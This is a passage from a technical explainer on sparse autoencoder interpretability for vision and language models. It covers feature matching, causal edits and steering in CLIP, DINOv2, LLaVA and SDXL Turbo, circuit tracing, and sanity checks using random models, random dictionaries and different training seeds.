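Suppose an attribute is present in 10 pictures. One feature is active on six of them, another is active on the other four, and neither is active anywhere else. The first feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, so its F1 score is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. The second also has a precision of 1, but its recall is 0.4, so it scores 0.57. Together they cover all 10 pictures with no false positives, so the pair scores 1. Feature splitting makes such cases likely, and a method that looks for one feature per attribute would miss the pair.

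Klotz and colleagues build the group one feature at a time. They select the feature that best matches the attribute, set aside the pictures it covers, and then select the feature that best matches the remaining pictures. They stop when another feature would no longer improve the group's F1 score, or when the group has three features.

Starting with the wrong feature can lower the final score. Suppose a third feature is active on all 10 labelled pictures and on five others. Its precision is 0.67, its recall is 1 and its F1 score is 0.8, the highest of the three features, so the method would choose it first. It covers every labelled picture, so the method would then stop with a score of 0.8. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend selecting features by the F0.5 score, which gives precision more weight than recall. The third feature's F0.5 score is 0.71 and the first feature's is 0.88, so the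 method starts with the first feature, adds the second and reaches a score of 1.

Groups matched the labels better than single features did for every type of autoencoder. However, larger dictionaries contain more candidates, so they produce more matches by chance, even when untrained. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

This method can't score a feature for something that nobody labelled, and mistakes in the labels lower a feature's score. For example, one group of features for striped breasts activated on a bird that had visible stripes but wasn't labelled as having them. Rare attributes are also a problem. For purple underparts, none of the pictures with the strongest activations showed that attribute.

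### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature can match a label without responding to the attribute itself. If most of the birds with striped bellies belong to a few species, a feature for those species will match "striped belly" quite well. To test whether a feature responds to the attribute itself, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. One set has 2,933 pairs of bird pictures in which, for example, a solid belly becomes striped while the bird, its pose and the background stay the same. The other has 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes, with one kind of object removed from one picture in each pair.

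For each edit, they checked whether the features matched to the attribute switched on or off:

$$\text{score} \;=\; \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

A group of features counts as on if at least one of its features is active. Δ<sub>add</sub> is the average change, over all pairs, in the group for the added attribute, where switching on counts as 1 and switching off as −1. Δ<sub>rem</sub> is the same average for the removed attribute. The score is Δ<sub>add</sub> − Δ<sub>rem</sub>. If the group for the added attribute switches on in 50% of pairs and the group for the removed attribute switches off in 30%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. The maximum is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where nothing was added.

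This score fell almost to zero for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations, a test that the average monosemanticity score had failed. But groups matched to attributes that the edit should not have changed still switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Some of these switches may come from editing errors. The researchers checked every pair of scenes by hand, but estimate that up to about 10% of the bird pairs contain errors.

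### How many features and how many active at once

The monosemanticity score and the edited pictures both suggest that a medium-sized dictionary has the clearest features on average. The table shows Pach and colleagues' results for Matryoshka autoencoders on CLIP's output, with about 20 features active per picture.

| Features | Average monosemanticity | Highest monosemanticity | Variance explained |
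|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 67% |
| 3,072 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 74% |
| 12,288 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 78% |
| 49,152 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 78% |

The average score peaks at 3,072 features, but the number of features above any given score keeps growing with dictionary size. A large dictionary is therefore more likely to contain a clear feature for a particular thing, though a randomly chosen feature is less likely to be clear. The perfect score at the largest size may mean little, because a feature that activates on just two nearly identical pictures would also get one.

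Allowing fewer active features makes them clearer but worsens reconstruction. Reducing the number per picture from 50 to one raised the average score from 0.07 to 0.37, but lowered the variance the dictionary explained from 75% to 31%. Klotz and colleagues found the best compromise between matching and response to edits at 16 to 32 active features, in dictionaries of 1,024 features.

They also tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features on CLIP. For everyday scenes, the match with human labels improved with size for all four types of autoencoder, mostly levelling off at 512 to 1,024 features. The response to edits often got worse beyond that point. The results for birds were more mixed:

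| Autoencoder | Match with labels, birds | Response to edits, birds | Response to edits, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Improves up to 2,048 features | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls beyond about 1,000 |
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Follows the match | Falls beyond about 1,000 |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows the match | Improves up to 2,048 |
| JumpReLU | Improves up to 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |

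Feature splitting could explain why a better match can come with a weaker response. A larger dictionary may replace a feature for striped bellies with features for particular striped species. Together, several of these features match the label well, but they may not switch on when an editor paints stripes on a bird of another species.

The pattern does not hold for every visual dictionary. With DINOv2 instead of CLIP, the losses at large sizes were milder, and the Matryoshka dictionary for birds responded best to edits at the largest sizes. Too little data may also explain part of the decline on birds, since the BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed new bird pictures worse as they grew, a sign of overfitting. PatchSAE learned from the much larger ImageNet and has twelve times as many features as the largest of these dictionaries, so the best size for a dictionary like PatchSAE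 could be well above 1,000 features.

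## Testing visual features by editing them

The pictures that most activate a feature show what tends to be present when the feature is active, but not whether the image model uses it. As with text, the autoencoder may have learned a pattern that later layers don't use, and the pictures for that feature would look just as similar to each other.

Heat maps can mislead too, because patches exchange information inside the model. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) traces a feature's activation back to the parts of the picture that drive it. In CLIP, these parts often differed from the patches the heat map highlighted.

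Researchers have to change a feature and watch the model's output to learn what the feature affects, because tracing only shows what causes it to activate.

### One edit, step by step

1. Run the image model up to the dictionary's layer and take the activation vector of each patch.
2. Encode each vector into feature strengths. Decode them again and subtract the result from the original vector, which gives the reconstruction error.
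3. Set one feature to zero, or to some other value, on some or all of the patches.
4. Decode the changed strengths.
5. Add the reconstruction error back.
6. Run the remaining layers and compare the output with the output for the unedited picture.

For one patch vector **x** and one feature *i*, steps 2 to 5 reduce to

$$\mathbf{x}' \;=\; \mathbf{x} + (f_i' - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where fᵢ is the old strength and fᵢ′ the new one. Suppose the vector is (3, 1.2), and the dictionary reconstructs it as (2.8, 1) from one feature along each axis. The error is (0.2, 0.2). Setting the second feature to zero gives (2.8, 0), and adding the error gives (3, 0.2). Only the second coordinate has changed, by exactly the strength of the feature.

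Without step 5, the edit would also have shifted the first coordinate. Such shifts matter in practice, since PatchSAE's reconstructions lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 3.5 percentage points even with no features edited. Researchers who skip this step need to compare the edited output with the output for an unedited reconstruction.

### Blue feathers and sand

Samuel Stevens and colleagues (2025) studied image models by repeatedly observing a prediction, forming a hypothesis about it and testing the hypothesis with an edit. In their main example, a classifier using CLIP's vectors identifies a photograph as a blue jay. The researcher selects patches on the bird's wing and sees which autoencoder features are active there, along with ImageNet pictures that strongly activate each feature. One set of pictures suggests that its feature represents blue feathers. If the classifier relies on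 blue feathers, suppressing this feature should change the prediction to a similar bird without them. When the feature was suppressed, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, which is similar to a blue jay but has no blue feathers.

The dictionary had 24,576 features and came from 100 million patch vectors at layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP encoder. The classifier was a single linear layer that distinguished 200 bird species with 79.9% accuracy. Three further edits also led to plausible neighbours:

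| Species in the picture | Suppressed feature | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace on the chest | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

A change in the predicted species is weaker evidence for the exact label than it seems, because removing a feature for blue jays in general would also push the classifier towards the next most similar bird. The ImageNet pictures help because they show similar colours on other subjects. Suppressing the same feature in other blue species would be a better test.

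Stevens and colleagues also tested edits to DINOv2 on segmentation, the task of assigning a category to every part of a picture. They trained a linear layer to sort patches into 151 categories. On average, the area shared by its predictions and the true regions was 35.1% of their combined area. The best systems score much higher, but the researchers only needed a way to observe the effects of their edits.

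In a beach scene, suppressing a sand feature on every patch, including those without sand, changed the sand's label to "earth, ground" in some places and "water" in others. The rest of the picture kept its labels. Suppressing a bed feature relabeled the bed as "pillow" and "table". Suppressing a car feature removed all the cars in a street and also a van, so the feature was probably broader than its name.

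These edits covered the whole picture, so they test whether a feature is specific as well as whether the model uses it. But they are selected demonstrations, and there is no figure for how often an edit works. The 79.9% and 35.1% are for the classifiers before any edit.

The same study compared the dictionaries of CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP had a feature for accidents that activated on photographs of crashed cars and planes and on cartoons of crashes. DINOv2 had features for parts of these scenes, such as crumpled metal in photographs, but none that covered all the styles. CLIP also had features for countries. One activated on American symbols and a portrait of George Washington, but not on a portrait of Louis XIV. Another activated on the Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols, but not on the Belgian flag.

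Stevens and colleagues suggest that captions teach CLIP to group pictures that look different but mean the same thing. That is plausible, but CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from different pictures. A missing feature is also weak evidence that DINOv2 lacks the concept, since dictionaries omit many things a model represents.

### How many of CLIP's features can steer it

To replace examples with a rate, Joseph and colleagues defined a score for steerability. They had CLIP compare each picture with 5,000 words, which gives a probability for every word. Then they set one feature to a high value on all patches and measured how the probabilities changed:

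$$S_f \;=\; \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{n\in I}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde P_n(v)-P_n(v)\big)^2$$

Here *I* is the set of pictures, Pₙ(*v*) is the probability of word *v* for picture *n* before the edit, and P̃ₙ(*v*) is the probability after it. If the edit moves nearly all the probability to one word that was unlikely before, the score is about 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over four such words, the score is 4 × (¼)², or 0.25. The researchers called a feature steerable if it scored above 0.10, the score for an even spread over ten such words.

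They tested 12,000 of the 49,152 features in a dictionary for CLIP's last layer, and 1,322 (11%) were steerable. About 100 of these sent all the probability to a single word. One made CLIP output "dragon" whatever the picture showed. Across the deeper layers, 10% to 15% of features were steerable.

The score measures how concentrated the effect is, not whether the words belong together or fit the pictures that normally activate the feature. A feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score 0.5. The edits used a strength of 150, chosen because higher values made no further difference, so the score has the same limits as steering on text.

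Neurons were steerable about as often as features, but there are far fewer of them. Joseph and colleagues could reach about 50 of the 5,000 words using a quarter of the last layer's neurons, and about 550 using a quarter of the features. The features reached 11 times as many words with 64 times as many directions, so their advantage comes from the number of features. On average, a single neuron in the sample reached more new words than a single feature.

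### Which layer to edit

Joseph and colleagues also used edits to correct CLIP's mistakes, which let them compare layers. In one task, CLIP classifies celebrity photographs as male or female, and blond hair misleads it. In the other, it classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and a background showing the wrong habitat can mislead it. For each layer, they found the features that were more active when the misleading property was present, set them to zero, and measured accuracy on the group of pictures that CLIP had classified least accurately.

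| Task | Before | Best result | Best result if other groups may lose up to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 77.8% | 81.1%, layers 7 and 8 | 86.7%, layer 9 |
| Birds | 22.4% | 24.6%, layer 2 | 36.6%, layer 5 |

Joseph and colleagues say their results favour the middle layers. They suggest that a diffuse property such as a background is easier to separate in early layers, before the model has mixed it with others, while a local one such as hair colour is easier to separate in later layers. But the best layer also depended on how much damage they allowed elsewhere, and the gains under the stricter condition are small. All the percentages for the celebrity group are multiples of 1/180, so the group probably contained 180 pictures and the edit corrected six of them. Two tasks are too few to give a rule for choosing a layer.

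Edits helped more against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" on an object and CLIP classifies the object as a tiger. The researchers found features in the last layer that were more active on pictures with added text, added others with similar directions, and set all 495 to zero. Accuracy on three collections of attacked pictures rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. A defence that adds a trained token to the text prompt scored 73%, 66% and 83%, and the two together scored 73%, 67% and 88%. The edit lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 percentage points.

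### Changing what LLaVA says about a picture

LLaVA gets its information about a picture from CLIP, so an edit inside CLIP can affect LLaVA's answers without changing its language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka dictionary on patch vectors from layer 22 of CLIP. They set one feature to a chosen value on every patch and passed the decoded vectors to LLaVA, without adding back the reconstruction error.

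Researchers gave LLaVA a blank white picture and asked it for a short love poem. As they raised a pencil feature, the poem first took on a pencil's attributes and finally became a poem about pencils. As they lowered a knife feature on a photograph of a cutting board, LLaVA first called the knives wooden utensils and then left them out, but it still described the board and the strawberries.

To measure how often this works, Pach and colleagues edited 100 features and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the answers. They compared the features with difference-in-means, a common steering method that takes the average activation vector for inputs with a concept and subtracts the average for inputs without it.

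| | Features | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|
| **Adding a concept** | | |
| Concept appears | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Answer still follows the request | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| **Removing a concept** | | |
| Concept disappears | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Unrelated content remains | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The features' advantage is almost entirely that they do less damage. When adding concepts, this may be partly because the edit was weaker, since the concept also appeared less often. The removal results are more convincing because both methods removed the concept equally often. Even so, nearly half of the removals failed on at least one criterion.

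In a second test, LLaVA answered with one word, and CLIP's similarity score measured how well that word matched the pictures that activate the feature. The score averages 0.185 for random pairs of pictures and class names and 0.283 for correct pairs. On a white picture, editing the feature raised the score from 0.212 to 0.259, or from about a quarter to three quarters of the way between those averages.

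The effect of editing a feature can be less specific than the feature itself. For example, a feature for golden retrievers could make LLaVA mention any kind of dog. Pach and colleagues suggest that the language model may not distinguish breeds well, or may not be perfectly aligned with the image encoder. They also note that some features detect a concept but have no clear steering effect.

### Editing pictures while a model generates them

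In an image generator, the effect of an edit is visible in the picture. Daujotas's *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (2024) describes early edits of this kind to CLIP's image vectors. Changing features such as those for golden retrievers, image borders and "two of something" altered the content or style of generated pictures but left them coherent.

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained dictionaries inside SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in one to four steps, guided by a text prompt. Eleven of the model's blocks bring in information from the prompt. They chose the four with the most influence on the picture and trained a TopK dictionary on what each block adds to the residual stream. One-step runs on 1.5 million prompts gave 384 million vectors per block, and the best dictionaries had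 5,120 features, of which 160 were active at each position.

An edit adds a feature's direction to the block's output at chosen positions, so a user can paint a feature onto one part of the picture. Without further training, the dictionaries also worked in the four-step process and in SDXL, the slower model from which SDXL Turbo was made. The edit has to change for SDXL, which runs once with the prompt and once without it, then amplifies the difference. Adding a feature to both runs would largely cancel the effect, so Surkov and colleagues add it to the run with the prompt and subtract it from the run without the prompt.

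The test moves features between two pictures made from the same noise but different prompts, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with a bunny instead. A segmentation model marks the animal in each picture. The edit then subtracts some of the features active on the bunny and adds some of those active on the pig. The test covers 296 pairs of prompts in nine categories, from changing an object to changing the style. It measures how well the edited picture matches the target prompt, which is the pig prompt in this example, and how much the picture differs from the original, as a measure of side effects.

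Surkov and colleagues report that features allowed finer control than neurons or a version of activation steering, although each block has ten times as many neurons as the dictionary has features. Features from one block worked best for adding, removing or changing objects, and those from another worked best for changing colour, background and style. The researchers had checked that, in every pair, the generator had drawn the relevant property and the segmentation model had marked it correctly, so results on unselected prompts could be worse.

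*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders for a different purpose, to make a diffusion model unlearn a concept. An evaluation of unlearning also has to measure how well the model can still draw everything else, because in the LLaVA results, two methods that removed concepts equally often differed by more than 40 percentage points in how much unrelated content they preserved.

### Turning an edited encoder back into a picture

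An encoder such as DINOv2 doesn't produce pictures, so an edit to its features normally shows up only as a changed label. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) make the change visible with a separate decoder that rebuilds a picture from patch vectors. They raise or lower a feature on the patches where it is most active, add only that change to the original vectors, and decode the result.

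Editing a feature can help separate properties that occur together. The pictures that most strongly activated one bird feature showed pale tail feathers, but many also showed a prominent tail or a bird in flight. Raising the feature's activation turned the tail bright white, which suggested that the feature represented colour.

To find out whether such pictures improve explanations in general, the researchers took 1,000 features and five pairs of similar pictures for each. They asked GPT-5.6-Terra which picture in a pair activated the feature more, after showing it different kinds of evidence. Guessing would give 50%. These are the results for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2:

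| Collection | Strongest pictures | Strongest and edited | Strongest and weakest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds (birds) | 66.3% | 68.2% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| CUB (birds) | 64.3% | 65.4% | 70.3% | 71.4% |
| Cars | 67.4% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
| ImageNet | 74.7% | 71.4% | 76.9% | 76.2% |

Edited pictures helped a little on birds and cars but slightly reduced accuracy on ImageNet. Showing the pictures with the weakest activation helped much more and requires no decoder. Anyone naming visual features should probably start with those pictures and use edits only for features that remain ambiguous.

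Gu and colleagues also found that the edited feature had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. They attribute this to limitations of both the autoencoder and the picture decoder. A visible change in one reconstruction therefore does not establish what a feature means.

Edits aimed at CLS features did better, at 87.0%. The decoder cannot use the CLS vector, so the researchers traced each CLS feature back to the patch features that influence it most and edited a weighted mixture of them. Editing one feature from car pictures this way made the headlights taller and brighter in several photographs.

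### Tracing circuits through a vision transformer

The edits so far link one feature to the final output. With a dictionary for every layer, researchers can also study which features produce which others. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on the residual stream at each layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained on labelled pictures. They described about 6,600 features by hand. Early layers mostly had features for colours and lines, and later layers had more for objects and their parts.

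They then estimated how much a feature *u* in one layer affects a class score *m* through a feature *d* in the next:

$$I(u\to d) \;=\; \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot(u-u_0)$$

Here u₀ is the median strength of *u* across the data. If *u* is 2 above its median, each unit of *u* adds 0.5 to *d*, and each unit of *d* adds 3 to the score, the connection is worth 3. The method starts with the most important features in the last layer, selects the features in the previous layer that contribute most to them, and repeats this back to the first layer. The selected features form a circuit. Kim and colleagues average each feature over all the patches to keep circuits small enough to read.

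The circuit for a picture of a Granny Smith apple started with features for green. A feature for round shapes appeared at layer 6 and one for round fruit at layer 8. From layer 9 onward, a feature specific to Granny Smiths dominated. Another circuit built a curve detector from line detectors, which came from colour contrasts, much as earlier researchers had found in InceptionV1.

A readable circuit could still be the wrong one, so the researchers measured how much of the class score the model keeps when it uses only the circuit. The scores below are averages over circuits of different sizes on 1,500 ImageNet pictures, on a scale from 0 for an empty circuit to 100 for the full model.

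| Circuit made of | Classifier | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Selected neurons | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Selected features | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

The evidence for the connections inside the circuits is weaker. Removing a circuit's features in one layer reduced the strength of its later features by about 54% on average, but removing features from random circuits also reduced it by 31% to 36%. The method also skips over the attention and MLP layers, so it indicates that one feature contributes to another without explaining how. Averaging over patches discards where in the image this happens.

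The circuits did help to reduce the model's reliance on misleading features. Freight cars in ImageNet often carry graffiti, and the circuit for that class included a graffiti feature. Kim and colleagues looked for such features in seven classes, using one picture per class, and removed them. The model became better at telling pictures of the real object from pictures with only the misleading property. Its score on this test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while its overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analyses all the training pictures in each class scored 0.917.

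### When an edit changes nothing

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) describes a clear case of failed edits. Sharma trained a convolutional network that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy, then trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on its last layer. Sharma tested eight features that seemed easy to interpret, including ones for landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings.

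The pictures already showed that these features did not correspond exactly to single concepts. The landing-gear feature also activated on engines, and all 50 of its strongest patches came from Boeing 737s, so it might equally be a feature for that aircraft. For each feature, Sharma then either blurred the part of the picture where the feature activated most strongly or set the feature to zero.

| Change | Average drop in the score for the correct class | Predictions changed |
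|---|---|---|
| Blur the strongest patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3 × 3 patches around the strongest | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3 × 3 area | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Set a random feature to zero everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |

The features therefore marked areas that matter, but only roughly, since blurring one patch had little effect and the larger area covers up to 18% of the picture. Removing a feature changed the score slightly but never changed the prediction.

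Sharma concludes that the network spreads its evidence over several features and places. The dictionary may also contribute to this spread. It explains 99.8% of the variance, and its L1 penalty is weak because it is averaged over all 8,192 features. If many features are active on each patch, the others may still carry most of the information after one is removed. Removing groups of related features would test both explanations.

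Joseph and colleagues consider three other reasons steering might fail in CLIP. The feature may have no influence on the output. It may work only together with other features, so that raising it alone produces activations that don't normally occur in the model. Or it may have an effect that none of the 5,000 words describes. Trying a range of strengths would help with the second problem, and a longer list of words would help with the third.

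The edit can also fail to change the features as intended, as when Gu and colleagues' target features moved the wrong way. Or it can change them correctly and the output can still be wrong, as when LLaVA turned a golden retriever into a generic dog. The predicted label is also a coarse measure of an edit's effect. Removing one of Sharma's features from the whole picture lowered the correct class's lead over the runner-up by 0.352, the largest effect of the eight, but the predicted aircraft stayed the same in all 50 pictures.

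## How far the features depend on chance and on the method's assumptions

An autoencoder produces a dictionary from any set of vectors, so finding easily described features in the dictionary doesn't prove that the model learned them. Researchers check this by testing random versions of the model or the dictionary, and by repeating the training from a different random start. The method also assumes that a model represents each concept as a direction. If a concept has some other shape, the autoencoder will still break it into directions, and the result may look like a set of ordinary features.

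### Models with random weights

Bricken and colleagues made a control by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model, which kept the weights' values but destroyed the structure produced by training. The dictionary learned from this control contained many features for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and the full stop. Other features activated on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX, a markup language for scientific writing, and the researchers could not work out what triggered them. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

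A later result seems to contradict this. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 features from each dictionary, then gave it the fuzzing test on marked tokens. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In many settings, the dictionaries for trained and random models also reconstructed activations about equally well.

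The test could still expose a meaningless dictionary. In another control, the researchers kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random starting vector every time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance.

A model with random weights passes the test because it still gives "dog" the same starting vector every time. If that vector is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by any matrix *W* gives

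$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big) \;=\; \sum_i f_i\,(W\mathbf{d}_i)$$

The strengths stay the same and only the directions change, so the result is as sparse as the input even if *W* is random. Real layers also contain non-linear functions, but these may not destroy this sparsity. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that word vectors became easier to decompose sparsely after passing through a random two-layer network. They leave open whether random networks mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

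Both findings can therefore be true. Features for single tokens are easy to describe, so they score well, but they reveal little about what the model has learned. This would also explain why the shuffled copy of Anthropic's model had a higher median automated score than the original. To measure how the kinds of features differed, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens. Entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one token, and ln 8, or about 2.1, if it is spread evenly over eight. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models but mostly stayed low in the random ones. However, entropy does not measure meaning, since the control with new vectors for every token had high entropy throughout.

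The overlap in scores also depends on the model. In Pythia-70M the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as models grew. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess, where dictionaries extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They advise reporting a randomised model's score alongside the real one's, because a high average could come from the text. They don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

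### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised the autoencoder instead. They compared ordinary dictionaries with three restricted kinds:

- With a frozen decoder, the feature directions stay at random values and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random start must stay at 0.8 or more.
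- With a frozen encoder, the weights that detect each feature stay random, while the thresholds and directions learn.

The researchers report that such dictionaries came close to fully trained ones on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Sparse probing picks the feature that best separates texts with and without some concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately a classifier can sort texts using that feature alone. In the causal editing test, a successful edit makes the model, for example, place Paris in Japan but still state that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing one fact and at preserving the others.

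No single restricted dictionary reached all of these scores. The table shows averages over three runs with BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each dictionary had 73,728 features, of which an average of 160 were active per token.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
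| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder nearly matched the trained dictionary on probing but did much worse on editing, and the soft-frozen one did the reverse. The frozen decoder's directions contained some information about the model, because the researchers drew them to match the overall spread of real activations. When they drew the directions uniformly instead, variance explained fell to 0.43 and the single-feature probing score to 0.67.

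Training can still change the soft-frozen dictionaries substantially, so they are not purely random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can combine 0.8 times the starting direction with 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it, which training chooses. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so if a feature reaches 0.6 with something the model represents, most of that similarity comes from training. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary underlying feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any random start. This rules out a close match, but not a partial one that is good enough for the tests. Their results with tighter limits are more informative. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, probing still reached 0.64 and editing 0.68.

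Some of the tests also do little to separate a failed dictionary from a trained one. An edit that changes nothing preserves all the other facts, so it can score about half the maximum for causal editing. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. The near-equal scores on that model are therefore more a fault of the test than evidence about the features.

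The trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across the models and layers. They did significantly better in 21 of the 30 on single-feature probing and in 20 on editing. With only three runs each, a gap that isn't significant is weak evidence of equality. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a rejection of autoencoders, and the results support that reading. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will follow a given concept by chance, so a probing score of 0.72 is much less impressive when random directions give 0.69.

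### Recovering known directions

Korznikov and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations whose underlying features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them in each activation. The autoencoders had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active features per activation, so both settings matched the data.

When all the underlying features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, had a close match (a cosine above 0.8) for only three of the 3,200 features. An autoencoder could therefore recover the features, but these three reconstructed the vectors fairly well in a different way.

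A second version gave the features very unequal frequencies, from about three in a million vectors to six in a hundred, which is closer to what researchers observe in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

These results show that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still be wrong, but the recovery rates may not apply to real models. The artificial features appear independently of one another, whereas real features are correlated. The artificial space is also crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in magnitude, so when 20 features are active, the other 19 add an error to the measurement of each one of about √19 × 0.1, or 0.44 of its typical strength. TopK also recovered directions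 best on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features. On real activations, however, restricted TopK dictionaries stayed as close to the trained TopK dictionary as the restricted dictionaries of other designs did to theirs, so TopK's success on artificial data does not prove that it finds the right features in a language model.

### Random controls on images

The evidence on images is thinner. Klotz and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with untrained ones and found that training hardly changes some scores for visual features, but does change the response to edited pictures. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries for four layers of CLIP with dictionaries of random weights by looking at the pictures that activated rare features. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 were clearer than the random ones, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The comparison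 has no scores, so it can't show how large the difference is.

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) reports results for dictionaries with frozen random directions on DINOv2 and SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP2. These dictionaries left 1.5 to 2.4 times as much variance unexplained as trained ones, while using two to five times as many features per patch. Learned directions are thus clearly better at sparse reconstruction on images, as they are on text. Neither study randomised the image encoder itself, which would be the closest equivalent of the experiments with shuffled language models.

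### Two runs on text

If features belong to the model, a second dictionary trained on the same model should contain them too. Bricken and colleagues ran a harder version of this test by training a second one-layer transformer from a different random start and learning a dictionary for it. For each feature in the first dictionary, they found the feature in the second whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 41 million tokens.

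The Arabic-script feature had a correlation of 0.91 with its counterpart in another model. The correlations were 0.92 for the DNA and Hebrew features and 0.85 for the base64 feature. Across the dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Bricken and colleagues took this as evidence that the features have some existence beyond one model.

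Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, made the test easier but reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 features on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same text in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired each feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by direction gave it the same partner, and both cosines were at least 0.7.

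Only 42% of the features were shared between dictionaries. For a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Bricken and colleagues' study at Anthropic, half of the features had a best match with a correlation below the median of 0.72, and the Arabic, DNA and Hebrew features were far above average. Bricken and colleagues also let several features share one match, compared activations instead of weights, and used a dictionary of only 4,096 features with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow and as more features are active at once, and rises with longer training. L1 dictionaries agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier work with small L1 dictionaries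 on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in both runs. However, Song and colleagues (2025) found TopK more consistent in their settings. Different numbers of dead features may explain part of this disagreement.

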